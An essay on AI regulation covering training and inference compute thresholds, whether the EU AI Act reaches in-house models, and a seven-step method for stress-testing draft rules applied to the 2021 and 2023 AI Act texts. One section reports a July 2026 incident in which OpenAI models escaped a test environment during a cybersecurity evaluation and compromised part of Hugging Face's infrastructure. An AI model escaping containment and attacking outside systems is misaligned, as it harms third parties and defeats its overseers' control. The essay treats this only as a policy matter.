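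How far developers can trade training compute for inference compute depends largely on whether someone can check the answers. Where answers are easy to check and failures are harmless, Villalobos and Atkinson thought developers could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 by using a million times more compute at inference. Formal proofs are an example, since a computer can verify every step. The two authors expected few economically important tasks to be like this, but mentioned hacking as a possible one. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks should take this larger estimate seriously. Legal advice and business plans are harder to check, so a user who generates a hundred plausible answers may not be able to tell which is best.

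Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times as much training and scored higher on every test at every reasoning setting. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more from each extra token on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests. This suggests that a lightly trained model may have the most trouble catching up on the tasks that frontier rules are concerned with, although a comparison of two models can't establish a general rule.

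The need for more computation per answer mainly limits widespread use. If each answer takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Ord thinks this would reduce the immediate effect of a powerful new system and might give governments some time to study it. It would do less to prevent misuse, because someone looking for information about chemical or biological weapons may need only a few good answers and so be able to use a lot of computation on each.

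Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of any given ability also falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. That estimate is very uncertain. An alternative average gives 27-fold without one outlying score level and 32,000-fold with it. If the median rate held, the cost of an ability that is now 10,000 times as expensive as an ordinary answer would fall to today's cost of an ordinary answer in a little over two years.

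### Inference used to train the next model

Developers can also use inference to produce synthetic training data. A model reasons at length about difficult problems, and a new model trained on its best answers may match their quality without the long reasoning. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to create training data for o3.

AlphaGo Zero repeated this process many times. In each round, the network played 25,000 games with the help of search, then learned to choose similar moves without it. The improved network started the next round. Within three days, the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

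It is less clear how well the same cycle works for language models. In October 2025, Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a company use it successfully with these models, and that it might plateau quickly. Ruiloba Portilla found favourable conditions for it, since developers are training smaller models on more data and inference is getting cheaper, but found no direct evidence that companies are running it.

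A compute threshold does not count the inference users run. The EU rules do count inference used to make private training data, so a company that relied heavily on this kind of inference could easily cross 10^25 FLOP. But Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. Until then, the company could keep improving its best model without anyone outside knowing. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

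### Does the AI Act apply to models used only in-house?

An incident in July 2026 made this question more pressing. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the Commission's AI Office, and its technical report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. In September, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued that companies can't assume the Act excludes such models.

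The difficulty is that the Act has different tests for systems and models. It covers an AI system once the provider sells it or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It covers a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

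*Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes from Recital 97 that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally. The recital exempts such use only if the model is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines treat internal use that fails either condition as a way of placing a model on the market.

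Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds support for wider coverage in the same recital. Under another sentence, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Pistillo argues that this describes most in-house use at AI companies, because employees need a model connected to tools and data before they can do much with it. A programming agent used by staff in a European office could be enough for the model to count. If in-house use did not count, Pistillo adds, the Act might cover a company's less capable internal systems but not the general-purpose ones most likely to pose systemic risks.

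The Act also exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research to develop products. On that reading, a small model built to study how AI systems fail would be exempt, but one that helped build the company's next commercial model would not. The Act does not apply to testing before a system goes into service either, so a model still being tested is harder to cover than one employees already use.

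Pistillo's argument is convincing for a model that staff in the EU use every day to build commercial products. Even Weil's reading might cover that model if it is essential to those products. However, both sides rely on a recital, which can help a court interpret the Act but cannot create duties. It is also unclear how a court would read "in the Union" if most of the staff worked elsewhere. Bastians and Herbosch think the July incident was reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally.

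### What current rules do about inference

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, requires them to account for inference compute, according to Ord. A developer should therefore not judge a model's risks only from quick answers if users could let it reason for hours. But the code's safety chapter is for developers of models that already have the extra duties. It doesn't extend those duties to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, however much inference compute people use to run it. Neither the AI Act nor the American rules have a threshold for inference, so in the EU such a model would get the extra duties only if the Commission designated it individually.

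In January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied that August, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the training-compute threshold might miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretched the words "cumulative" and "training" quite far. Caputo also thought the Act's focus on models was becoming a weakness, because agents and other systems built around models could become significant sources of risk.

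A threshold for inference, the computation spent when a model is used, would be hard to write. If it counted all the computation a model used after release, it would mostly measure how popular the model was. If it counted the computation used for one answer, it would have to apply to users and cloud companies as well as developers, and the developer might not know how much computation was used. Inference can also run in many smaller data centres at once, which makes it harder for a government to monitor than a large training run.

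Ord instead suggests a second, lower training threshold. A rule could cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model with more than 10^24 whose developer had trained it further to use large amounts of inference well. This would include the model in Ord's example. Ord concedes that it would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut, when clarity is what makes thresholds attractive. A regulator could also test a model's abilities directly, allowing it a large amount of inference.

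Ord would still keep training thresholds. Models with a lot of training can also use extra inference, so the most capable ones will probably continue to be those trained with large amounts of computation. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this, since models with more training scored higher at every level of inference. The plateaus also limit how far a smaller model can catch up. These are good reasons to use a training threshold to find the strongest models, but a regulator trying to control one dangerous ability can rely on it less, because a model below the threshold may need to produce only a few answers, using a lot of inference for each, to cause harm.

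## How to test a draft rule against scenarios

A drafter can check a compute threshold with growth rates and a calculator, but most of a rule consists of definitions and duties. To test those, the drafter has to imagine specific situations in the future and work out what the text would require in each one. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the rule's aim precisely enough to recognise failure.
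2. List the assumptions behind the text.
3. Pick the few that matter most and could fail during the rule's life.
4. Build scenarios in which they fail, including one that nobody thinks likely.
5. Apply the actual wording to concrete cases.
6. Change the text, or choose a warning sign and plan a response.
7. Record what the rule leaves unprotected, and why.

These steps combine several methods, most of which military planners and governments developed for plans and policies in general.

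### Where the steps come from

Much of the procedure comes from assumption-based planning, which the American research institute RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. Army planners had been projecting current trends into a single most likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that this was reasonable during the Cold War, but that no single future was very likely once the Soviet bloc collapsed. RAND's researchers instead started from an existing plan, asked what its writers had assumed about the world, and looked for events that could prove those assumptions wrong. The method suits legislation because a draft law is already a written plan.

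RAND also developed robust decision making, which uses computer models. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan performs across a range of plausible futures. Analysts then look for common features among the futures in which the plan fails. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) says the approach includes assumption-based planning.

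The British government uses a simpler workshop method, called policy stress-testing or wind tunnelling. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes how groups of officials imagine living in different scenarios and judge whether each policy option would still work, need changes or be redundant.

The European Commission has a foresight tool, number 20 in the Better Regulation toolbox that officials use to assess new laws. According to Anghel (2024), the Commission made foresight a political priority in 2019 and added it to its Better Regulation guidelines in 2021. The revised guidelines came out that November, more than six months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the officials who assessed the Act did not have the tool.

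It might not have helped them much. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) covers the tool in about four pages. Training slides from EIPA, an institute that teaches public officials, explain where to use foresight in an impact assessment. Officials look for links to foresight work when they define the problem, compare the law's objectives with "megatrends", and consider how those trends affect the law's impacts. They should also include questions about the future in public consultations. These steps could improve the reasoning behind a law, but they don't include applying its draft articles to a future case.

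### The aim and the assumptions

Suppose a government is drafting this rule in early 2027:

*The provider of a chatbot with more than one million monthly users must tell each user, at the start of a conversation, that the chatbot is a machine. A chatbot is a computer program that replies in text to text typed by a user.*

The rule would apply from January 2029, and the drafters expect it to last until the end of 2034.

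**Step 1.** The drafters need an aim specific enough to show whether the rule has failed. One such aim is "A person in conversation with a machine should know that it is a machine." The rule fails if people don't know, and it is wasteful if companies have to give notices that tell people nothing new. "Promoting transparent AI" is too vague an aim, because almost any result would be consistent with it.

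A broad aim exposes more gaps, including some the drafters never meant to close, while a narrow one keeps the test manageable but may miss a problem just outside it. Either can work as long as the drafters choose before they see any results. Otherwise they will be tempted to redefine the aim to fit what the rule turns out to do.

**Step 2.** They ask what has to be true of the world for each part of the text to serve the aim. Dewar and colleagues advise looking at statements that reflect a choice. The drafters chose "replies in text" over "communicates", presumably because of how they expected people to use chatbots.

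| Words in the rule | Assumption behind them |
|---|---|
| "replies in text to text typed by a user" | People converse with machines by typing and reading |
| "tell each user" | The person who needs the notice is the one using the chatbot |
| "more than one million monthly users" | A few large providers account for most conversations |
| "at the start of a conversation" | Conversations have a clear beginning |

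Drafters easily overlook assumptions that seem obvious to them. When Dewar and colleagues studied a planned Army doctrine, they found 15 assumptions that its writers had stated and eight they had not. Of the nine that the researchers printed as examples, only the unstated ones arguably mattered to the plan. In a later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar suggests giving outsiders a list of the plan's assumptions, with a note that these are all the planners could think of. Readers then tend to add something that seems too obvious to have been left out.

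**Step 3.** An assumption deserves testing if its failure would force a significant change to the rule and a plausible event could make it fail during the period that matters. For the chatbot rule, that period is nearly eight years, from drafting in early 2027 to the end of 2034. Drafters who count only from the date of application would miss any changes in the first two years.

To find such events, RAND's researchers asked 16 security analysts and Army officers to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army's role now was. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. People testing the chatbot rule could imagine waking in 2034 and having to say whether it still worked. They might ask whether most people now spoke to machines aloud, or whether machines wrote to people who had never asked for contact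 with them. Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders were almost better at this than members of the organisation.

If the list is too long, the drafters can rank the assumptions by importance multiplied by probability. Dewar and colleagues allow this but advise against cutting much at this stage, because an event that seems improbable may still happen, as the disappearance of the Soviet threat to Europe did. For the chatbot rule, the drafters could test three of the assumptions and drop the one about when conversations begin, since a provider could repeat the notice.

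### Building the scenarios

**Step 4.** Drafters can use scenarios that someone else has published, write their own, or have a computer generate a large number of them.

Published scenarios save time and may include changes the drafters would not have considered. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that differ in six respects: how capable AI is, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against them. They are deliberately broad, and the office encourages departments to write more specific versions.

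Scenarios built from a rule's failed assumptions are relevant to the rule because they start from what it depends on. Dewar contrasts them with the well-researched scenarios that organisations often buy from consultants and then struggle to relate to their own plans. But scenarios built from a list of assumptions can't reveal an assumption that nobody listed. A drafter with time for four scenarios could therefore build three from the list and borrow the fourth from someone else.

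Computer-generated futures are most useful for testing the numbers in a rule. They can't help drafters decide what its words cover, such as whether a phone call counts as "text". An analyst could vary the number of chatbot providers and the way users are spread among them, then calculate how many people would receive a notice in each of several thousand combinations. The analyst might find that the million-user threshold works in most futures but fails whenever no provider has more than a few per cent of the market. The drafters would then know to monitor providers' market shares.

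For the chatbot rule, three short scenarios are enough:

- **Speech.** By 2031 most people talk to AI aloud, and companies use it to answer their phones.
- **Assistants.** People have AI assistants that write messages and negotiate for them, often with others who did not choose to deal with a machine.
- **Small developers.** The large chatbot services have closed. People run free models on their own phones, using apps from thousands of small developers.

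The first two scenarios have already begun. Few people expect every large service to close, so including that scenario makes the drafters consider a market unlike the one they know. None of these scenarios requires AI to become more capable than it is today.

### Applying the wording to cases

**Step 5.** For each case, the drafters ask who the rule covers, which duty applies to them and from when. Starting with present-day cases helps, because a rule that already gives odd results needs fixing whatever happens later.

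| Case | Who has a duty | What the duty is | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: a text chatbot with 5 million users | The provider | Notice to users from January 2029 | Yes, from 2029 |
| Today: a search engine with 20 million users | The provider, because it replies in text to typed text | Notice to users from January 2029 | Yes, without any notice |
| Speech: an AI answers a bank's phone line for 3 million callers a month | Nobody | None | Perhaps not |
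| Assistants: a tenant's AI assistant, from a provider with 5 million users, emails the landlord about the rent | The assistant's provider | Notice to the tenant; unclear whether the landlord is also a "user" | The tenant does, the landlord may not |
| Small developers: 5,000 apps with 2,000 users each | Nobody | None | Perhaps not |

In the landlord's case, the provider could comply fully with the rule while the person the rule should protect remains unaware. The small developers together have 10 million users, ten times the threshold, but none reaches it individually.

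Drafters can test a rule in a group or at a desk. The Government Office for Science suggests a workshop of up to 16 people, split into groups that each take one scenario, lasting 90 minutes to two hours. The organisers should tell participants not to alter a scenario to make the policy work better, and should watch for groupthink and for people defending their favourite option. A workshop brings in different views and may produce solutions, but the office calls a single session "rough and ready".

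A desk exercise is slower but leaves a better record. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested the rules of five Australian universities this way. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring method before starting, and kept evidence from the documents for every judgement. If a document did not address a point, Poudyal did not count that as permission or prohibition. The main evaluation of 75 cases took 15 days. Anyone testing a law could use the same precautions, preferably with a second person applying the text independently, because disagreement between the two about a case would reveal an ambiguity.

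### Responding to failures

**Step 6.** The drafters need new wording for the speech and assistant cases. They could define a chatbot as a system that holds a conversation with a person "by any means", and require the provider to make sure "every person it converses with" knows it is a machine. The rule would then cover the bank's callers and the landlord, but not an ordinary search engine.

The drafters then need to run all the cases again, because new wording can create new problems. For example, if the tenant edits the assistant's message before sending it, is the landlord conversing with the assistant or the tenant? This question did not arise under the original rule.

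If the drafters keep the million-user threshold because a regulator could not supervise thousands of small developers, they can choose what Dewar calls a signpost, an event or threshold that shows an assumption is failing. The signpost could be two consecutive annual surveys finding that providers below the million-user threshold account for more than a fifth of chatbot conversations. Dewar also recommends shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. As a hedge, officials could draft an amendment in advance that makes app stores check for the notice. Whether they could adopt it quickly would depend on the powers the law gives them.

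A signpost has to be hard to dispute. Dewar and colleagues considered how the Army would know that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that even several UN interventions would not settle the matter. Their more successful example comes from the oil company Shell, which was planning an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. Shell's price forecast depended on European countries continuing to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35% of their markets, so its planners listed Soviet politicians and economists whose rise would suggest that relations were about to improve. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist he brought to Moscow as his chief adviser in 1985.

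**Step 7.** Finally, the drafters record the failures they have accepted. For the chatbot rule, the entry might read: "People who use apps with fewer than a million users may receive no notice. We accepted this because the regulator could not supervise thousands of developers. We will reconsider if the survey figure passes 20%." Someone reviewing the law in 2032 could then tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

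Ministers or legislators should approve these entries. Dewar and colleagues say planners should find foreseeable problems and leaders should decide which to act on. They also warn planners against quietly leaving important assumptions off the list. Publishing the record would let outsiders challenge it, though drafters may be less frank if they know opponents will read it.

### Published tests of AI rules

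Few people have published tests of AI rules, and none of the exercises described here is reported to have changed the wording of an AI law.

The closest example is *Stress-testing EU policies*, a pilot study for the European Parliament's research service completed in November 2021. Andersen, Lunkeit and colleagues tested the proposed AI Act along with EU rules on workers' rights and state aid. They looked for signs of flexibility in each text, considered how EU law had performed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and explored the consequences of unlikely but severe events. For the AI Act, these were a large-scale cyberattack and a flood affecting Europe and the rest of the world.

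Those scenarios could show whether the Act would hold up in an emergency. But neither involved a change in how companies build or sell AI, so neither was likely to make anyone consider general-purpose models. That same month, Slovenia's presidency of the Council circulated its proposal to exempt the developers of such models. The study's main lessons are about how to run a test, such as using mixed groups to work out each event's consequences.

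Britain has used AI scenarios more widely. According to the Government Office for Science, departments have tested policies against a set developed in 2023. The office's 2026 publication describes how the health department adapted the new set, interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check that the scenarios were credible. The department used only the three scenarios with advanced AI. This was a sensible way to study the pressures advanced AI would create, but it could not show what would happen to a policy that relied on AI if progress slowed. The case study explains how the department built its scenarios but reports no resulting policy changes.

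CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise held in Canada in spring 2025 with officials, academics and business people. The exercise was meant to plan national strategy, not to test a rule.

Poudyal's study is the most detailed, although it concerns university policies, not law. It covered 133 public documents and 15 scenarios in five groups. Within each group, the activity stayed much the same while the AI took on more of it. In one group, an AI helped a student privately with lectures, then attended class in the student's place, then represented the student in an appeal.

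The documents gave a clear answer, or named someone who could decide by a proper procedure, in 16 of the 25 cases where AI only assisted a person. They did so in four of the 25 cases where a person delegated a task to AI, and in none of the 25 where AI acted largely alone. Overall, 55 of the 75 cases had neither. The documents never directly contradicted each other, and in every case they named someone who might be responsible, but in 50 cases they did not give that person adequate criteria or a procedure for deciding. A quick reading would probably have missed this, because naming a dean or committee can seem to settle the case.

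Poudyal wrote the scenarios, scored them and checked the results alone, using strict standards, so another researcher might find fewer failures. The study also covered only public documents, and a university may have internal procedures that would settle some of the cases.

### Does testing lead to better rules?

There is very little evidence on whether stress-testing a rule makes it work better. Andersen and colleagues hypothesized that policies might perform better after a stress test. Their pilot suggested that even a few scenarios could reveal weaknesses in a law, but they did not compare tested laws with untested ones. They also found no earlier case of anyone testing legislation against events from outside its field.

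Such a comparison would be hard to make, because a country can't adopt two versions of the same law and see which lasts longer. Dewar and colleagues pointed out that nobody can judge a planning method by following one plan unless a competing plan runs alongside it. The Government Office for Science also accepts that it is hard to prove afterwards that foresight work caused an improvement.

Dewar's book offers two examples from RAND's own work. In late 2000, RAND researchers noticed that a manufacturing company's plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar says the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. In 1987, the researchers found that a proposed military doctrine depended on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed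 the doctrine to address this. The United States kept its lead, so we can't know whether the change would have helped. The examples show that the method can uncover hidden assumptions, but not that it produced a better outcome, and both come from people who developed it.

Poudyal's results are better evidence that a test can find gaps, but the study did not examine whether universities with unclear rules handled real cases badly. The case for testing a draft law therefore depends mainly on the time it could save. A workshop takes an afternoon and a careful desk exercise takes a few weeks, while correcting an adopted law can take years, so testing may be worthwhile even if most tests find nothing useful.

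### How tests go wrong

Drafters who write only a slow, a medium and a fast scenario for AI progress would miss other differences that can affect whether a rule works. In two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI reaches the same level of capability by 2030. But in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete to build the best systems, freely available models are nearly as good as private ones, and misuse is widespread. A rule designed for a handful of large developers might work well in Slow Burn and fail in Open Frontier.

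Another common mistake is to test a summary instead of the rule's actual wording. "Chatbots must identify themselves as machines" would pass in all three scenarios, because every reader would assume it covered the bank's phone line and the tenant's assistant. The problems are in the words "text", "user" and "one million", which the summary leaves out. Workshop organisers often prefer a summary because participants have little time and may not be lawyers. They could instead hand out the two or three most important clauses in full and put a lawyer in each group.

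New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2019) warns of confirmation bias when officials apply their own policies to scenarios, and recommends asking what might "break" the policy. It may help to ask someone outside the drafting team to try to make the rule fail.

Timing is harder to get right. The wording can't be tested until it's drafted, but by the time a government publishes a draft, ministers have usually approved it and may not want to reopen it. Andersen and colleagues warn that stress-testing may have little value if it happens only at the end. They suggest a light test for every legislative proposal and a more thorough one when a law comes up for review. They also strongly recommend involving policymakers, who are more likely to act on a weakness they have seen for themselves.

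Testing an EU draft rule once before publication would not be enough, because the Council and Parliament can rewrite any article. The AI Act's compute threshold fell tenfold in the last ten days before the deal, so anyone who had tested the earlier figure would have had to repeat the test.

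## What a test could have caught in 2021 and 2023

The AI Act proposal of 21 April 2021 and the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023 are both old enough for a retrospective test. The test is to apply the procedure to evidence that was public on each date and see what the drafters could have found. Hindsight makes it easy to be unfair to them.

### Hindsight and dated evidence

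Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 article), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One account described fighting between British and Gurkha forces in 1814. Students who read only the account gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those also told that the British had won gave it 57%. False endings had the same effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those told no outcome. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 11 percentage points.

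The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark about British officers learning caution than students who believed the British had lost. Likewise, a line about chatbots in a 2020 discussion of language models stands out to a reader today because ChatGPT followed.

Trying to ignore the outcome does not solve this. In later experiments, Fischhoff found that people overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and what other people had known. The evidence for the bias is not uniform. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the study, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Guarding against the bias is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

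The most practical safeguard is a dated evidence list, with the tester building the scenarios only from what was public on the day. This can exclude strong evidence. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment that raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more training computation. It would make an excellent argument against the 10^25 threshold, but the researchers published it the week after the deal, so the tester can't use it.

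A dated list does not remove the bias completely, because whoever compiles it knows which documents turned out to matter. Adding evidence that pointed the other way helps, and the drafters had plenty of it in 2021. The European Commission's impact assessment includes a survey in which 13% of European businesses used AI to optimise processes or equipment and 10% used it to process language. Most of the survey's categories were single tasks, such as spotting anomalies or forecasting prices. To an official in Brussels, a model that could do hundreds of different jobs would have looked like an exception.

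### GPT-3 and the April 2021 proposal

By the day of the proposal, the following was public:

- January 2020: OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models.
- May and June 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3 and began offering access to it.
- January 2021: OpenAI presented DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions.
- February 2021: researchers published an account of a workshop on GPT-3 held the previous October.
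- 25 March 2021: OpenAI announced that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3.

For a drafter, the most useful item is the workshop account in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021). One participant thought GPT-3 had too many abilities for anyone to anticipate all its uses. Several expected larger models to keep improving, and most agreed that models combining text with images or sound would become more common. Some thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results.

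By March, this was already a business. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were using the model, which produced 4.5 billion words a day. One company used it to summarise customer complaints, another to search news archives, and a third to let a fictional character hold conversations. OpenAI invited developers to try health care and education next.

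This evidence supports a scenario like this one: "By 2025 a few companies sell access to models that can write, answer questions and make pictures. Thousands of other companies have built products on them, including some for hospitals, schools and employers. Rivals offer similar models, and some people talk to a model directly." Each part extends something that was already on sale or that specialists expected.

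The procedure starts with present-day cases, so the first is GPT-3. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council paper that sets governments' comments beside the Commission's text, includes the draft's definition of an AI system. The definition covers software made with listed techniques that can produce outputs, including "content", for "a given set of human-defined objectives". GPT-3 fits, but a careful tester would have questioned the word "objectives". OpenAI explained that developers could "program" the model by showing it a few examples, so the company building a product chose the objective and could change it the next day without anyone retraining the model.

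GPT-3 would not have counted as high-risk, because OpenAI described it as a tool for search, conversation and completing text, and none of those uses was on the high-risk list. As in the earlier example of the hiring program, OpenAI would have had no high-risk duties. Suppose, though, that 30 of the 300 applications built on GPT-3 had a listed use. The estimates attached to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion imply one-off costs of €9,000 to €14,500 for each, or €270,000 to €435,000 in total. Thirty companies would have paid to check products built on the same model, which none of them could fully examine.

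They would also have found faults they couldn't fix at the source, such as the racial, gender and religious biases that Tamkin and colleagues reported in GPT-3.

The European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) therefore fails the test on a product that was on sale four weeks before publication, without any need to consider 2025. According to the draft's memorandum, the law should address concerns that "can reasonably be anticipated in the near future", and by that standard it should have covered general-purpose models.

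The draft followed EU product liability law in assuming that a product has one well-defined purpose. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, later identified this as the assumption that failed. Officials had some of the facts they needed to question it. Their impact assessment mentions that advanced models work with billions of parameters and that companies have to scale up to compete, but as part of an argument that different national rules would hurt small companies. Its half-page on how the problem would evolve describes one future, in which there are many more AI products in more sectors, more ethics codes are written and the public may lose trust, but companies make AI the same way as before.

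A drafter looking for a remedy could have started from OpenAI's own practice of reviewing each application before launch, requiring safeguards such as limits on use, and watching for misuse. A developer that sold access online could therefore know a good deal about how customers used its model. The draft could have required developers to test for known faults and inform the companies building on their models. Bruegel similarly said of GPT-4 that a developer can't list every use in advance but usually knows of some risks, such as biases in the training data. Monitoring customers would have been harder once people could download similar models and run them privately, so the drafters would have had to test that case too.

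The test would also have exposed a smaller gap in the duty to disclose deepfakes. The duty did not cover text, although someone at the October workshop had suggested a law on disclosing AI-written text.

ChatGPT's success would have been harder to predict. The workshop account lists chatbot behaviour among GPT-3's abilities and gives running a suicide hotline as an example of a use that would be hard to make safe. A drafter could therefore have expected people to seek advice from a general chatbot at some point, but nothing on the list would have justified predicting about 100 million users within two months. This hardly matters for the wording, because the draft would have treated a chatbot with one million users the same as one with 100 million.

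### The December 2023 threshold

The drafters of the threshold had less time but more numbers. By 8 December 2023 they could have used three kinds of published evidence.

Drafters had Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate that efficiency in image recognition was improving about 1.7-fold a year, but the standard estimate for language models did not appear until 2024. In 2022, researchers estimated that the computation used to train notable models was doubling about every six months, or growing fourfold a year. Erben and colleagues later found four- to fivefold annual growth for 2018 to 2024, so most of that growth was already visible in the earlier estimate. Jones's 2021 experiments with board games had examined the trade-off between training and inference, and Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 review estimated that a tenfold cut in training computation would require 10 to 100 times more computation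 for inference.

A drafter could first have asked what the threshold would mean by August 2026, when the Commission would be able to enforce it. At the only efficiency rate on the list, a developer could by then match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using:

10^25 ÷ 1.7^2.65 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Applying a rate from image recognition to language models would have been a cautious guess. That guess supports this scenario: "In August 2026 a company releases a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It is as capable as a 10^25 model from 2023. Customers can pay for 10 to 100 times more computation on difficult questions, and it then performs like a 2023 model trained with 10^26."

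Under the agreed text, this company has none of the extra duties unless the Commission designates its model individually. The test would therefore have shown that the threshold would miss capable models within three years, and that the law would depend heavily on the Commission's willingness to designate models below it. Such a model arrived after about a year, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 at about a third of the threshold.

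The drafters could then have asked how many models would be above the threshold. Suppose they wanted it to stay at the same distance from the largest training runs until the duties began in August 2025, about 20 months after the deal. With fourfold growth a year, they would have needed:

10^25 × 4^1.65 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The Spanish compromise of 28 November had set the threshold at 10^26, and the negotiators lowered it to 10^25. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended returning to 10^26 because the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. But the higher threshold would probably have left out GPT-4, and the negotiators may have preferred to cover it and accept a longer list of models later. A test could have shown them how long that list was likely to get, though not that their choice was wrong.

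Reasoning models would have been the hardest development for a test to catch in 2023. The recital on "cumulative" computation shows that the negotiators knew further training could improve a model, but nothing on the list suggested how much a small amount of reasoning training could improve it.

Erben and colleagues wrote that a year earlier they would probably not have anticipated how much computation developers would move to training after the first run, as DeepSeek did with R1. If specialists in compute thresholds would have missed this in 2024, it is unreasonable to expect negotiators to have foreseen it in 2023. Their admission is more credible because hindsight bias normally leads people to exaggerate what they would have known.

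### The verdicts

The verdicts below are about whether someone could have foreseen each development from the public evidence. "In kind" means that a drafter could have expected the development to happen eventually, but could not have predicted how soon or how strongly.

| Development | Public evidence by that date | Wording that fails | Likely fix | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2021** | | | | |
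| One model behind hundreds of products | More than 300 applications using GPT-3 | High-risk duties depend on intended use | Make developers test models and inform companies building on them | Plainly foreseeable |
| AI-written text that passes for human writing | GPT-3; a workshop suggestion for a disclosure law | Deepfake duty covers only images, audio and video | Add text | Plainly foreseeable |
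| People asking a general chatbot for medical or legal advice | GPT-3 could act as a chatbot | A general chatbot has no listed use | Make developers assess likely uses as well as stated ones | Foreseeable in kind but not in timing or size |
| About 100 million people using a chatbot within two months | None | No additional wording | None needed | Not reasonably foreseeable |
| **December 2023** | | | | |
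| The same ability from less training | A 1.7-fold yearly fall in image recognition | "Greater than 10^25" | Use other evidence to cover models below the number | Plainly foreseeable |
| Many more models above the threshold | Fourfold yearly growth in training compute | "Greater than 10^25" | Choose 10^26, or a number that rises | Plainly foreseeable |
| Much better answers from more inference | Board-game experiments; the 2023 review | Only computation "used for training" counts | Test models with plenty of inference | Foreseeable in kind but not in timing or size |
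| Large gains from a little reasoning training | Smaller gains from fine-tuning | Every training operation counts equally | Judge models near the threshold by test results | Not reasonably foreseeable |

The eight developments are on the list because they turned out to matter. A real test in 2021 would also have included scenarios that led nowhere. So although four of the eight were rated "plainly foreseeable", a tester would not necessarily have predicted half of what happened.

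*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* is much more pessimistic. It argues that new abilities can't be anticipated from earlier models, and cites the late addition of general-purpose models to the AI Act as proof that "emergence defeats prediction". The argument fits the gains from reasoning training quite well, but it doesn't fit the AI Act example. Drafters in 2021 only had to notice that hundreds of companies were using GPT-3 for different purposes, not predict what GPT-4 would be able to do.

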